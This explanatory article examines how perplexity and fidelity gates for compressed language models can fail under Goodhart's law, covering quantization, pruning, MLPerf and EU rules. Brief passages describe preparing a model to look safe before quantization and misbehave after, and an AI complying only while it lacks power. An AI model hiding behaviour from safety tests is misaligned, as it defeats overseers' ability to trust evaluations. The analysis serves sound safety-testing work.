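# Goodhart's law and the use of perplexity and fidelity as safety tests for compressed language models

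## How compressed language models are tested before deployment

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers often compress a model before deploying it by rewriting the weights in a smaller form, so that it fits on cheaper hardware and answers faster. This produces a different model, and developers must decide whether it is close enough to the original to release. They usually base the decision on a few measurements that take little computation, such as how well the compressed model predicts a standard text.

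Perplexity and fidelity are proxies, quantities that people measure in place of the property they want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The law matters here because companies now run compressed models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by following procedures or calling tools. People then use a number chosen as a guide to text quality as evidence of safe conduct too.

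Here, the *reference model* is the original, uncompressed model. A *build* is one compressed version of it. An *acceptance gate* is a rule that allows a build to be deployed if a measurement meets a set threshold.

### What compression does to the weights

The main reason to compress a language model is to save memory. The weights take up most of the memory a running model needs, and storing them at lower precision also reduces the traffic between memory and processor, which raises the number of tokens per second, as the survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, takes up 14.97 GiB at 16 bits per weight and 4.58 GiB in a common 4-bit format, according to *Perplexity*, a documentation page for llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on ordinary computers.

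That 4-bit format is an example of quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes the usual reduction as going from 16 or 32 bits to 8, 4 or even 2. In the simplest scheme, the software divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale *s* for each block, and replaces each weight *w* with the whole number *q* nearest to *w*/*s*. When the model runs, it uses *s* × *q* instead of *w*. Four bits allow only sixteen values of *q*, so nearly every weight changes slightly.

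Pruning sets some weights to zero and, in its simplest form, leaves the others unchanged. Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they contribute least. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the model, while structured pruning removes whole neurons or layers. The scattered zeros left by unstructured pruning save memory or time only if the storage format and the hardware can skip them.

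Low-rank truncation works on a whole weight matrix at once. A singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites an *m* × *n* matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each with a singular value that gives its size. Truncation keeps the *k* largest and discards the rest. The result can be stored as two thin matrices with *mk* + *nk* numbers instead of *mn* (*AA-SVD*, 2026). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, keeping 1,024 singular values halves the storage, and keeping 2,048 or more saves nothing. The method relies on the hypothesis, stated in the thesis *Compression Trinity* (2026), that these matrices hold more parameters than they need and have a low intrinsic rank. Where the hypothesis is slightly wrong, the model loses entire directions in its internal space, and every input loses any component it had along them, so the error has a structure that rounding noise lacks.

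Engineers also combine the methods. In *SPQ*, Yao and Gultepe (2026) truncated a model's attention projections, pruned neurons in its feed-forward layers and stored all its linear layers at 8 bits. Their main argument for the combination is that it gives better perplexity than any of the three methods alone at equal compression.

### The measures and what they leave out

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. The tester feeds the model a text of *N* tokens and records the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next:

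$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, measured in nats. A perplexity of 6 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among six equally likely tokens. Contributors to llama.cpp conventionally use the test portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, on which Llama 3 8B scores about 6.23. Since the absolute value means little alone, testers divide a build's perplexity by the reference model's. The logarithm of this ratio is the extra loss per token caused by compression, so a ratio of 1.00 means no extra loss.

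Perplexity is calculated only from the probability a model assigns to each actual next token in text that somebody else wrote, so it doesn't measure the quality of the model's own writing. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, observed that degenerate, repetitive output can score a lower perplexity than the text it replaced. According to llama.cpp's documentation, fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant, typically makes perplexity worse even though human raters find the outputs better. Developers train models to refuse largely through this kind of training, so perplexity on encyclopedia text is a doubtful guide to whether refusals have survived compression.

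KL divergence takes in the whole list of candidate tokens. At each position the tester compares the reference model's probabilities with the build's, and then averages over positions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{build}})=\sum_{v}p_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}{p_{\mathrm{build}}(v)}$$

A KL divergence of zero means the two models' distributions are identical. The measure is closely related to perplexity. If the reference model had generated the test text, the compressed model's expected extra loss per token would equal the KL divergence exactly, and on real text the two stay close. One 3-bit build in llama.cpp's table has a perplexity ratio of 1.149. The logarithm of that ratio, which is the extra loss per token, is 0.139, and the build's mean KL divergence is also 0.139. A test that already limits perplexity therefore gains little from also limiting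 mean KL divergence on the same text.

KL divergence weights each token's term by the reference model's probability. This makes it very sensitive when the build gives almost no probability to a token that had non-negligible probability under the reference model, a problem that *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) notes for extreme low-bit quantization. It is much less sensitive when the build makes an unlikely token more likely. Suppose the reference model begins its reply to a harmful request with a compliant word once in a thousand times, and a build does so once in twenty, with the relative probabilities of all other words unchanged. Compliance at that position is fifty times as likely, but the KL divergence there is 0.046 nats, not far above the 0.031 that the 4-bit build of Llama 3 8B averages over ordinary Wikipedia text.

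Top-1 agreement is simpler, the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first:

$$\mathrm{Agreement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_v p_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)=\arg\max_v p_{\mathrm{build}}(v)\big]$$

Averaging over tokens gives every position equal weight. Kaplan objects that a wrong space, which is invisible, counts as much as a wrong digit, which can make an answer false. The llama.cpp documentation gives figures for both these averages and the worst individual tokens.

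| Build | Perplexity ratio | Mean KL | Top-1 agreement | Worst 1% of tokens lose at least | Worst 0.1% lose at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 4-bit format | 1.014 | 0.013 | 94.7% | 11 points | 26 points |
| Llama 3 8B, 4-bit format | 1.028 | 0.031 | 91.9% | 20 points | 56 points |
| Llama 2 7B, 2-bit format | 1.108 | 0.109 | 85.6% | 40 points | 79 points |
| Llama 3 8B, 2-bit format | 1.565 | 0.445 | 71.1% | 87 points | 99 points |

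The last two columns give the fall in the probability of the correct next token, in percentage points. A 4-bit build raises perplexity by less than 3 percent, but for one token in a thousand, that probability falls by more than 50 percentage points.

Benchmark accuracy comes closer to measuring usefulness. The most common benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and it depends only on which option the model ranks highest. It also hides changes that cancel out. If 40 answers go from right to wrong and 40 others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. Kaplan cites 2024 work by Dutta and colleagues that found large numbers of these flips even when scores were equal.

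The remaining measure looks inside the network. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the activations, the intermediate numbers that a layer puts out. The tester feeds *n* inputs to a layer of the reference model and to the same layer of the build, and collects the outputs in matrices *Y* and *Ŷ*. The products *K* = *YYᵀ* and *L* = *ŶŶᵀ* record how similar the layer's responses to each pair of inputs are. After centering both, which removes the average response, the tester computes

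$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\langle K_c,L_c\rangle}{\|K_c\|\,\|L_c\|}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and each norm in the denominator is the square root of a matrix's sum of squares. A value of 1 means that the layer groups its inputs in the same way as before. It does not mean identical outputs: CKA stays at 1 if compression rotates all the outputs together or doubles them, though the next layer would receive quite different numbers.

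*Fidelity Is Not Safety* (Kennedy and Kennedy, 2026) uses 1 − CKA as a probe of this sort, with pure Gaussian noise as input. Noise takes almost no effort to generate, but it may rarely resemble the particular patterns of activity that real prompts produce in a layer.

Perplexity, KL divergence and top-1 agreement also don't measure how a compressed model's errors carry forward. The tester supplies the text, so the model makes each prediction from the correct preceding words, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. In use, it continues from its own output, so an agent that makes a mistake at step three carries it into step four.

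### Why testers rely on them

Testers use these methods mostly because they require few resources. Perplexity needs only a text, with no labels. KL divergence also needs a recording of the reference model's outputs, which takes up 37 GiB of disk space for Llama 3 on WikiText-2, but the tester can reuse it for every build. Kennedy and Kennedy's noise probe needs no text and takes about 30 minutes for a 27-billion-parameter model on an Apple M2 Ultra. MMLU needs labels, but they already exist, and scoring a question only requires comparing the probabilities of the answer letters.

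*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the community published hundreds of quantized builds of a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Running a full benchmark suite on each would be expensive, which adds to the pressure to rely on KL and perplexity. Yet the paper finds that these measures stop ranking builds once the builds are close to the reference model. Practitioners know that the numbers are rough. The Hugging Face post *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, in which a publisher of quantized builds uses these measures to compare his own work, opens with the warning that "KLD is not everything, PPL is even less so".

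### An acceptance gate and what it tolerates

Kennedy and Kennedy describe a gate that runs three of these checks in sequence. The tester first computes perplexity on 40 windows of 1,024 tokens from WikiText-2, and the build passes if its perplexity is at most 1.15 times the reference model's. The build then answers 513 MMLU questions, nine per subject, without worked examples in the prompt, and its accuracy must stay inside a confidence interval. Last, the tester sends random inputs through the layers of both models and compares their activations by CKA or cosine similarity.

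They call the 1.15 limit "the standard acceptance band" but cite no source for it, and they give no general cut-off for the probe. The gate is best read as a plausible example of common practice. The MMLU check is loose because a score on 513 questions is imprecise. If a model answers 60 percent of them correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about four percentage points, or about 22 questions, to either side.

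The perplexity limit sounds stricter. A ratio of 1.15 allows an average of ln 1.15 = 0.14 nats of extra loss per token, or about 5,725 nats over the 40 × 1,024 = 40,960 tokens of the test text. If the extra loss were spread evenly, the compressed model would give each correct token 87 percent of its original probability, and hardly anyone would notice.

However, the formula doesn't require the damage to be spread evenly. If a token goes from almost certain under the reference model (probability 0.99) to very unlikely under the build (0.01), its log loss rises by ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 nats. The budget allows about 1,250 such reversals, roughly one in every 33 tokens, if nothing else changes, and more if the build improves elsewhere in the text.

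Real builds fall between these extremes. The 2-bit build of Llama 2 7B in the table has a ratio of 1.108, well within the limit, but the probability of one correct token in a thousand falls by at least 79 percentage points. The reference model gave each of those tokens a probability of at least 0.79, and the build gives it at most 0.21. llama.cpp's numbers depend on its implementation, and its documentation warns against comparing them with those of other projects.

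Perplexity measures damage only on the test text. Wikipedia articles are unlikely to contain a user's request to write malware, or the point in a maintenance procedure at which an agent must stop and ask, so a compressed model could reverse its behaviour in every such situation and keep a perplexity ratio of 1.00.

### What counts as safe agent behaviour

Here, an agent behaves safely if it refuses harmful tasks, follows the procedure it has been given, and stays within its instructions. Refusal has an accepted measure, the refusal rate, or the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

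An agent can follow a procedure correctly and still go beyond its instructions. Suppose an agent must restart a server by following a written list of ten steps, with an extra step if the system is in maintenance mode. It fails to follow the procedure if it skips the backup, changes the order or takes the maintenance branch at the wrong time. It goes beyond its instructions if it completes all ten steps correctly and then deletes the old log files, which nobody asked for. Kennedy and Kennedy score recall of the steps, choice of branch and the number of invented steps separately. The problem they found in their low-rank builds, after these had passed the gate, was invented steps.

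The definition leaves out much of what people also call safety, such as bias or resistance to determined attackers. Its advantage is that a tester can observe each part directly by giving the agent tasks and reading what it does. This takes longer than computing perplexity because someone has to write the tasks, run the agent from start to finish and judge the transcripts.

### Comparison with a reference in industry and regulation

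Gates like this are also used outside research papers. In the MLPerf Inference benchmark suite, hardware makers compete on how fast their systems run standard models. A contestant could gain speed by compressing a model until its answers deteriorate, so the organising consortium, MLCommons, sets a minimum quality. For Llama 2 70B, contestants run the model on 24,576 question-and-answer samples and compute three ROUGE scores, which measure the overlap of words and phrases with a given answer. All three must exceed 99 percent of the 32-bit reference model's scores, or 99.9 percent in the stricter category. The reference model scores 44.43 on ROUGE-1, so an entry in the looser category needs about 43.99. The average length of the answers must also stay within 10 percent of a fixed value.

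MLCommons considered perplexity and MMLU for this purpose but decided against them, partly because neither accounts for the whole generated text. Its later rule for Llama 3.1 405B requires 99 percent of the 16-bit reference model's score, measured by ROUGE-L for summaries and exact match for fact-retrieval tasks. Contestants in the main division may calibrate a model for quantization but not retrain it, as Dell Technologies explained for an earlier round. These rules are stricter than a 15 percent margin on perplexity, and they apply to the text the model generates. But they are meant to keep a speed contest fair, and a compressed model could comply with every harmful request without losing ROUGE points on general question-answering.

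European regulation includes a rule for comparing models on safety. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to the most advanced models. It exempts a model from independent external evaluation for a given risk if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a safe reference model. A safe reference model is, broadly, one that was on the market before the chapter appeared or has been through the full risk assessment.

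To qualify, the model must raise no materially different risk scenarios that the company can reasonably foresee. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin. It must also have no known differences from the reference model, such as in its safety mitigations or tendencies, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

Unlike the gates above, the benchmark condition treats capability as the danger, so a lower score counts as reassurance. Compression usually lowers scores if it changes them at all, so a compressed build of an approved model would tend to meet this condition even if it had lost refusals. Detecting that loss is left to the condition about known differences. Compression is a known difference, but whether a company should foresee harm from it depends on what experiments with compressed models have found,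 and a company can learn that its own build has lost refusals only by testing for them.

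## Goodhart's law and its four variants, applied to a pass mark

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote the sentence behind Goodhart's law, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". For example, central bank officials may notice that two quantities move together, try to control one by changing the other, and find that the link weakens.

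Two decades later, Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The wording most people quote is from a 1997 article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, which is arguably older, holds that the more people use an indicator to make social decisions, the more others will corrupt it.

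*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and gives a simple model of each. This is useful here because neither Goodhart's description of a broken correlation nor Campbell's description of people who cheat obviously fits an engineer who computes perplexity once and compares it with a limit.

### The pass mark as a model

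Their model starts with a set *S* of possible states. Each state *s* has a value *G*(*s*) for the goal, which the person in charge, whom they call the regulator, can't use directly. The regulator relies on a metric *M*(*s*), chooses a threshold *c*, and admits the states

$$A=\{s\in S : M(s)\ge c\}$$

This is already an acceptance gate. The states are the builds a developer might deploy, and *G* is how safely each one acts as an agent. A higher *M* must mean a better score, so the metric for a perplexity gate is minus the logarithm of the perplexity ratio. A limit of 1.15 on that ratio puts *c* at −0.14.

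Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. They count the threshold as selection pressure, so a regulator can apply that pressure without searching for the highest possible *M*. They also mention stronger kinds of pressure, such as evolution, in which the survivors of one round produce the candidates for the next. Developers do something similar when they take the best settings from one batch of builds, vary them and test again.

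### Regressional: the score contains noise

In the regressional variant the metric equals the goal plus an error:

$$M=G+X,\qquad X\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)$$

A build with a high *M* probably has a high *G*, but probably a high *X* too, so its score tends to overstate its safety. In a perplexity test, some of *X* is luck, because a given sample of Wikipedia suits some builds better than others. Some of it also depends on which weights are damaged. Suppose two builds are equally damaged overall, one mostly in weights that matter for encyclopedia prose and the other mostly in weights that matter for refusals. The second build will get the better perplexity.

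If *G* and *X* are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, each has an average of 0. With the pass mark at *M* = 0, a quarter of the builds that pass then have *G* below 0. On a plot with *G* on the horizontal axis and *X* on the vertical, the builds are spread evenly in every direction around the origin. The builds that pass, those with *G* + *X* > 0, span 180 degrees, and the ones among them with negative *G* span 45 degrees.

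Under the same assumptions, the share of passing builds that are below average is always half the pass rate. If one build in ten passes, 5 percent of the passing builds are below average. If nine in ten pass, 45 percent are below average, and with no gate it would be 50 percent. A lenient gate can therefore remove the badly broken builds and still leave the tester knowing very little about the rest.

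Noise of this kind doesn't make a stricter pass mark harmful, however. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected goal at a given score. If both errors and goals are normal and the error averages zero, it is

$$\mathbb E[G\mid M=m]=\mathbb E[G]+\big(m-\mathbb E[G]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

With equal variances, each extra point of *M* brings half a point of *G* on average, so a higher *M* always means a higher *G* on average. For this reason, Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls this the most benign of the four variants. It also calls it the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same.

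### Extremal: the relationship changes

A proxy can track a goal well among ordinary cases and fail in unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways for this to happen. In model insufficiency, the regulator has learned a simplified relationship that is roughly right where the observations came from:

$$M=G(s_i)+G'(s_i)$$

Here *G′* is everything the simplification leaves out. It is small in the observed region and grows outside it, like the higher-order terms of a polynomial approximated by a straight line.

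An invented example shows how this could mislead a tester. Let *x* be the extra loss per token, and suppose the share of refusals a build loses is *x* + 20*x*². A mildly compressed build with *x* = 0.01 loses 1.2 percent of its refusals. A tester who has seen only such builds, and assumes the share lost is proportional to *x*, will expect a build at the 1.15 limit, where *x* = 0.14, to lose about 17 percent of its refusals, but it will lose 53 percent.

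In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs from one region to another, even if the regulator has learned it perfectly for the region observed:

$$G=\begin{cases}M+x, & M\le a\\ M+y, & M>a\end{cases}$$

Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which depends on height differently below and above the top of the atmospheric boundary layer. Their formula puts the boundary between regimes at a value *a* of the metric. For compressed models, the regime is more likely to change with the compression method. Quantization and low-rank truncation damage a model in different ways, so a perplexity ratio of 1.10 may not go with the same behaviour in both cases. A limit based on experience with quantized models may therefore be wrong for truncated ones.

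This case is extremal because of how the builds are made, even though a build that barely passes has an unremarkable *M*. Developers usually want the smallest build that still passes rather than the highest *M*, and searching for it leads them to aggressive settings and new methods. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition covers this case because it includes selection that pushes the states, and not only the metric, into a region where the old relationship fails.

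Garrabrant's post also gives a purely mathematical example. We draw points whose coordinates are two positively correlated normal quantities, allowing only points inside a large disc, and keep the one with the largest horizontal coordinate. At first, drawing more points increases both coordinates of the selected point, because they are correlated. With enough draws, though, the disc's boundary determines the outcome instead of the correlation, and the selected point lies near the rightmost tip, where the vertical coordinate is back at zero.

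A fixed memory budget is a boundary of this kind. Any bits a developer allocates to the weights most useful for encyclopedia text are unavailable for other weights. Among builds of equal size, the one with the lowest perplexity could therefore have the fewest bits left for everything that perplexity doesn't measure.

### Causal: the developer changes the score by another route

Compression gives a fairly clear picture of why perplexity might indicate safety in the first place. Damage to the weights is a shared cause of both:

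$$\text{perplexity}\;\longleftarrow\;\text{compression damage}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{unsafe behaviour}$$

High perplexity is then a symptom of damage, and damage is a reason to expect unsafe behaviour. The inference holds only while damage is the main thing that moves perplexity. Now suppose a developer tunes the build on text that resembles the test text:

$$\text{tuning}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{perplexity}\;\longleftarrow\;\text{compression damage}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{unsafe behaviour}$$

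If damage adds 0.18 nats of loss per token, the perplexity ratio is 1.20 and the build fails. The developer then tunes it until the loss on encyclopedia text falls by 0.08 nats, which lowers the ratio to 1.11, and the build passes. If the tuning affected only prose style and vocabulary, the build refuses as many harmful requests as before. If the tuning repaired the weights more generally, both the perplexity and the refusal rate improve, and nothing has gone wrong. The perplexity score is the same in both cases.

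Manheim and Garrabrant describe three causal effects, which differ in where the regulator intervenes.

One is an intervention on the shared cause itself. If a company fixes the damage at one level, for instance by requiring the same 4-bit format everywhere, the remaining differences in perplexity and in behaviour come from separate error terms. The builds may all be safer than before, but perplexity no longer helps to choose among them. The same thing happens in their model of an ignored shared cause, in which

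$$M\sim\mathcal N(X,\sigma_m^2),\qquad G\sim\mathcal N(X,\sigma_g^2)$$

For any fixed value of *X*, the metric and the goal are uncorrelated.

A metric can also fail when the goal influences it through an intermediary and the regulator sets that intermediary. For example, a model's tendency to refuse affects the replies that reach a tester, who counts the refusals. If an engineer adds a filter that replaces harmful replies with a polite refusal before they reach the tester, the measured refusal rate rises but the model's tendency doesn't change. Users of the filtered product may well be safer, but anyone who runs the same build without the filter will get a lower refusal rate than the tester measured.

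The last is metric manipulation, in which the regulator changes only *M*. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters grades. A developer who tries different test texts until one gives a ratio below 1.15 does much the same.

#### Selecting and intervening

Garrabrant points out that the causal variant disappears if one only picks from existing options by their proxy values. His example is choosing algorithms by their performance on test inputs. The choice doesn't change how any of them performs, so it can't break a causal link. A gate works the same way, because the build exists before the tester measures it and the test doesn't change it.

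But much of the work before the gate consists of interventions. In many quantization methods, the developer calibrates by running sample text through the model and adjusting the rounding to keep the errors on that text small. Bit allocation gives more bits to the layers where rounding would do the most harm, which is often measured by loss or by distance from the reference model's outputs. If the developer calibrates on Wikipedia text and the gate also tests on Wikipedia text, the score is already a target before anybody applies the pass mark.

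Retrying after a failure falls somewhere between selection and intervention. A developer who makes twenty builds with random settings and keeps those that pass is only selecting, while one who studies why a build failed and changes the settings to reduce that particular loss is intervening. Garrabrant wrote that he couldn't think of a good AI example of the causal variant, but calibrating the compression on the kind of text used in the acceptance test is a plausible one.

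Gao and colleagues use "causal Goodhart" more loosely, as a generalisation of the regressional variant that includes cases of pure selection, such as picking longer answers because length and quality share a cause. Manheim and Garrabrant would class those cases as regressional or extremal effects made worse by a mistaken causal assumption. Their narrower usage is more helpful for compression because it separates what a tester does when applying the pass mark from what a developer does beforehand.

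### Adversarial: somebody else has a stake in the score

The remaining variant needs at least two parties with different goals. Garrabrant considers it the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original observation. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by whether the regulator has offered an incentive.

Without an incentive, they speak of adversarial misalignment, and their main case is named after Campbell's law. Subscript *R* marks the regulator and *A* the other agent:

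$$M_R=G_R+X,\qquad M_A=G_A\cdot X$$

The agent knows which metric the regulator will use and first selects states with high *M_A*, the product of the agent's goal *G_A* and the error *X* in the regulator's metric *M_R*. This product is large when *G_A* and *X* are both high or both very negative. A negative *X* lowers *M_R*, so the regulator's threshold tends to discard the negative cases and leave mostly states the agent wanted. If *X* averages zero, *M_A* and *G_A* are uncorrelated over the full set of states and become correlated only after the regulator has selected.

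Suppose a publisher of compressed models wants to offer very small files and knows that users screen builds by perplexity. The publisher makes many builds and releases the small ones that happen to score well on the usual test text. A perplexity limit is then much less useful for screening these builds, even though every published number is correct.

With an incentive, the case becomes a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, perhaps untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The regulator adds the metric to what the agent wants:

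$$G_{A}^{\,\text{new}}=G_{A}^{\,\text{old}}+M_R$$

In the normal cobra effect, the agent finds and changes another cause of the metric, one that the regulator had overlooked or that had never varied. For example, a team whose bonus depends on passing the gate might discover that tuning on encyclopedia text is the easiest way to pass. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects, as when the team makes several hundred builds and submits the one that scores best. This worsens the regressional or extremal problem without changing any causal link.

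Someone can also deliberately prepare a model to look safe before quantization and misbehave after it. A safety test of the reference model then gives no assurance about the quantized build.

The other party could in principle be the model itself. Garrabrant gives the example of a superintelligent AI that does what people want only as long as it lacks the power to do otherwise. Gao and colleagues expected no such effects in their 2022 experiments because they judged the GPT-3-series models they used too weak for adversarial strategies. They warned against extrapolating to stronger models.

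### How much selection is too much

A common reading of Goodhart's law is that harder optimization eventually does harm. Gao and colleagues tested this with reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its output. In the simplest setup, best-of-*n*, a language model wrote *n* answers and the experimenters kept the one that the proxy scored highest.

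The true score rose at first and later fell, although the experimenters had only selected among finished answers. They fitted it with

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones. The peak lies at *d* = *a*/2*b*, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. They attributed the decline mainly to the extremal variant, because noise of the simple kind would have let the true score keep rising.

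The KL divergence inside the root gives a rough way to compare best-of-n selection with a pass mark. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers amounts to about 6 nats of selection, and choosing the best of 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried, amounts to about 10. A pass mark that admits a share α of builds applies ln(1/α) nats, which is 0.7 if half pass and 0.1 if nine in ten do. Picking the best of 300 builds comes to 4.7 nats. The comparison is only rough because answers differ from builds, and because Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. They note that a very small but well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour a lot while adding little KL divergence, which is a problem for fidelity limits too.

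El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the same question mathematically in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write *M* = *G* + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between measure and goal, keep only the top share α of candidates by *M*, and calculate the correlation ρ_α between *M* and *G* among those candidates. For most of the paper they assume that ξ is independent of *G*. The result depends on the tail of ξ, which describes how often very large discrepancies occur.

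If goal and discrepancy are both normal, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponential, *G* improves up to a point and then stays flat however strict the selection, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law, with many more huge values, the correlation turns negative, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal rises, then falls to the level it would have with no selection.

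The drop occurs because a build that needs a large power-law error to reach the pass mark is likely to overshoot it by a wide margin. A build with a low *G* needs a larger error than one with a high *G*, so the very highest scores tend to belong to worse builds. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the selected region as increasingly dominated by models with a large discrepancy. If the goal has the heavier tail instead, the measure becomes an excellent guide among the highest scores.

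El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed discrepancies. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal over all candidates, selecting a share smaller than

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$$

can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, one should keep about the top half. With 0.99 one can go down to 14 percent, and keeping only the top 1 percent takes a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, a gate that nine builds in ten pass needs a correlation of only 0.74. The tail results thus give little reason to fear that a lenient pass mark selects too hard. They matter much more when somebody ranks hundreds of builds and takes the winner.

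In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the strong assumption of independence and sorted the outcomes into four forms.

| Form | Correlation among the highest scorers | Average goal as selection hardens |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | reaches its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | no condition | stays below its maximum |
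| Strong | no condition | falls to its minimum |

Their formal definition of "strong" is stricter than the 2024 version, for which a negative correlation was enough. They find the benign form whenever the goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more, whatever the dependence between the two. In their heavy-tailed example, a large discrepancy tends to go with a low goal, and raising the selection threshold drives the average goal toward zero, its lowest possible value. Surprisingly, the average falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts it to a quarter with a tail parameter of 3, and to a sixteenth with a parameter of 5, which gives a lighter tail.

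With a perplexity gate, the discrepancy probably depends on the goal. The metric has a practical ceiling near zero, because a build seldom predicts text much better than its reference model, but there is no such limit to how badly an agent can behave. If a build behaves terribly and still passes, its discrepancy is about as large as the harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss this case, where the goal has a long tail and the measure doesn't, and conclude that the danger depends mostly on the goal's bad tail. They call the argument somewhat speculative because their theorems don't cover it.

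They also have a formal version of the gap between a fixed test and use. Let *T* be the test data, ω an algorithm and 𝓛 its loss. The test measures the average loss on *T*, whereas performance in use is the average loss on data from 𝒟(ω), a distribution that the algorithm itself influences:

$$M_T(\omega)=\mathbb E_{x\sim T}[-\mathcal L(x,\omega)],\qquad G(\omega)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D(\omega)}[-\mathcal L(x,\omega)]$$

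Perplexity on WikiText-2 is measured on fixed text, whereas an agent continues from its own earlier steps. In a toy simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 settings for a recommendation algorithm whose test underestimated how strongly past content shaped a user's tastes. Test score and true score had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting had a true score of 56,539, but the setting with the highest test score had a true score of 986. They don't offer this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the candidate with the highest test score can be far from the best even when the two scores are well correlated.

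### Whether a failed gate is Goodhart's law at all

One objection is that Goodhart's law doesn't apply if a tester computes perplexity once, on a build that nobody tuned for it, and the build turns out to be unsafe. Perplexity was then the wrong test from the start, and no optimisation had corrupted it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) distinguishes these two problems in its account of benchmarks, which it says are valid only while scores correlate with the capability in question and lose that correlation once people optimise for them. A measure that never had the correlation can't lose it, and Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires that optimisation cause the collapse.

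*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law, because an imperfect measure that is equally imperfect at high scores hasn't stopped being a good one. The post adds that the term would cover nearly everything if it covered every failure to optimise perfectly with imperfect information, and suggests reserving it for losses beyond the expected error. It also criticises the adversarial class as too broad, because that class includes both badly designed incentives and falsified reports. Manheim replied that the later paper had acknowledged that the adversarial class was less clear and needed more work. He sees failures among several agents as single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

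Part of the reply to the objection is that a pass mark does weaken the correlation, even if nobody tunes anything. In the example with standard normal *G* and *X*, the correlation between *M* and *G* is 0.71 over all builds, 0.52 among the top half and 0.38 among the top tenth. Something similar probably happens with perplexity. A build that produces gibberish has very high perplexity and can't follow a procedure, so perplexity is correlated with the ability to follow a procedure over the full range of builds. The pass mark removes the builds that made this correlation strong. The forum critic knew that restricting the range shrinks the correlation but thought this was irrelevant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the shrinking correlation as their formal measure of Goodhart's law. They disagree with the critic about what the term covers, but the tester's evidence is equally weak under either definition.

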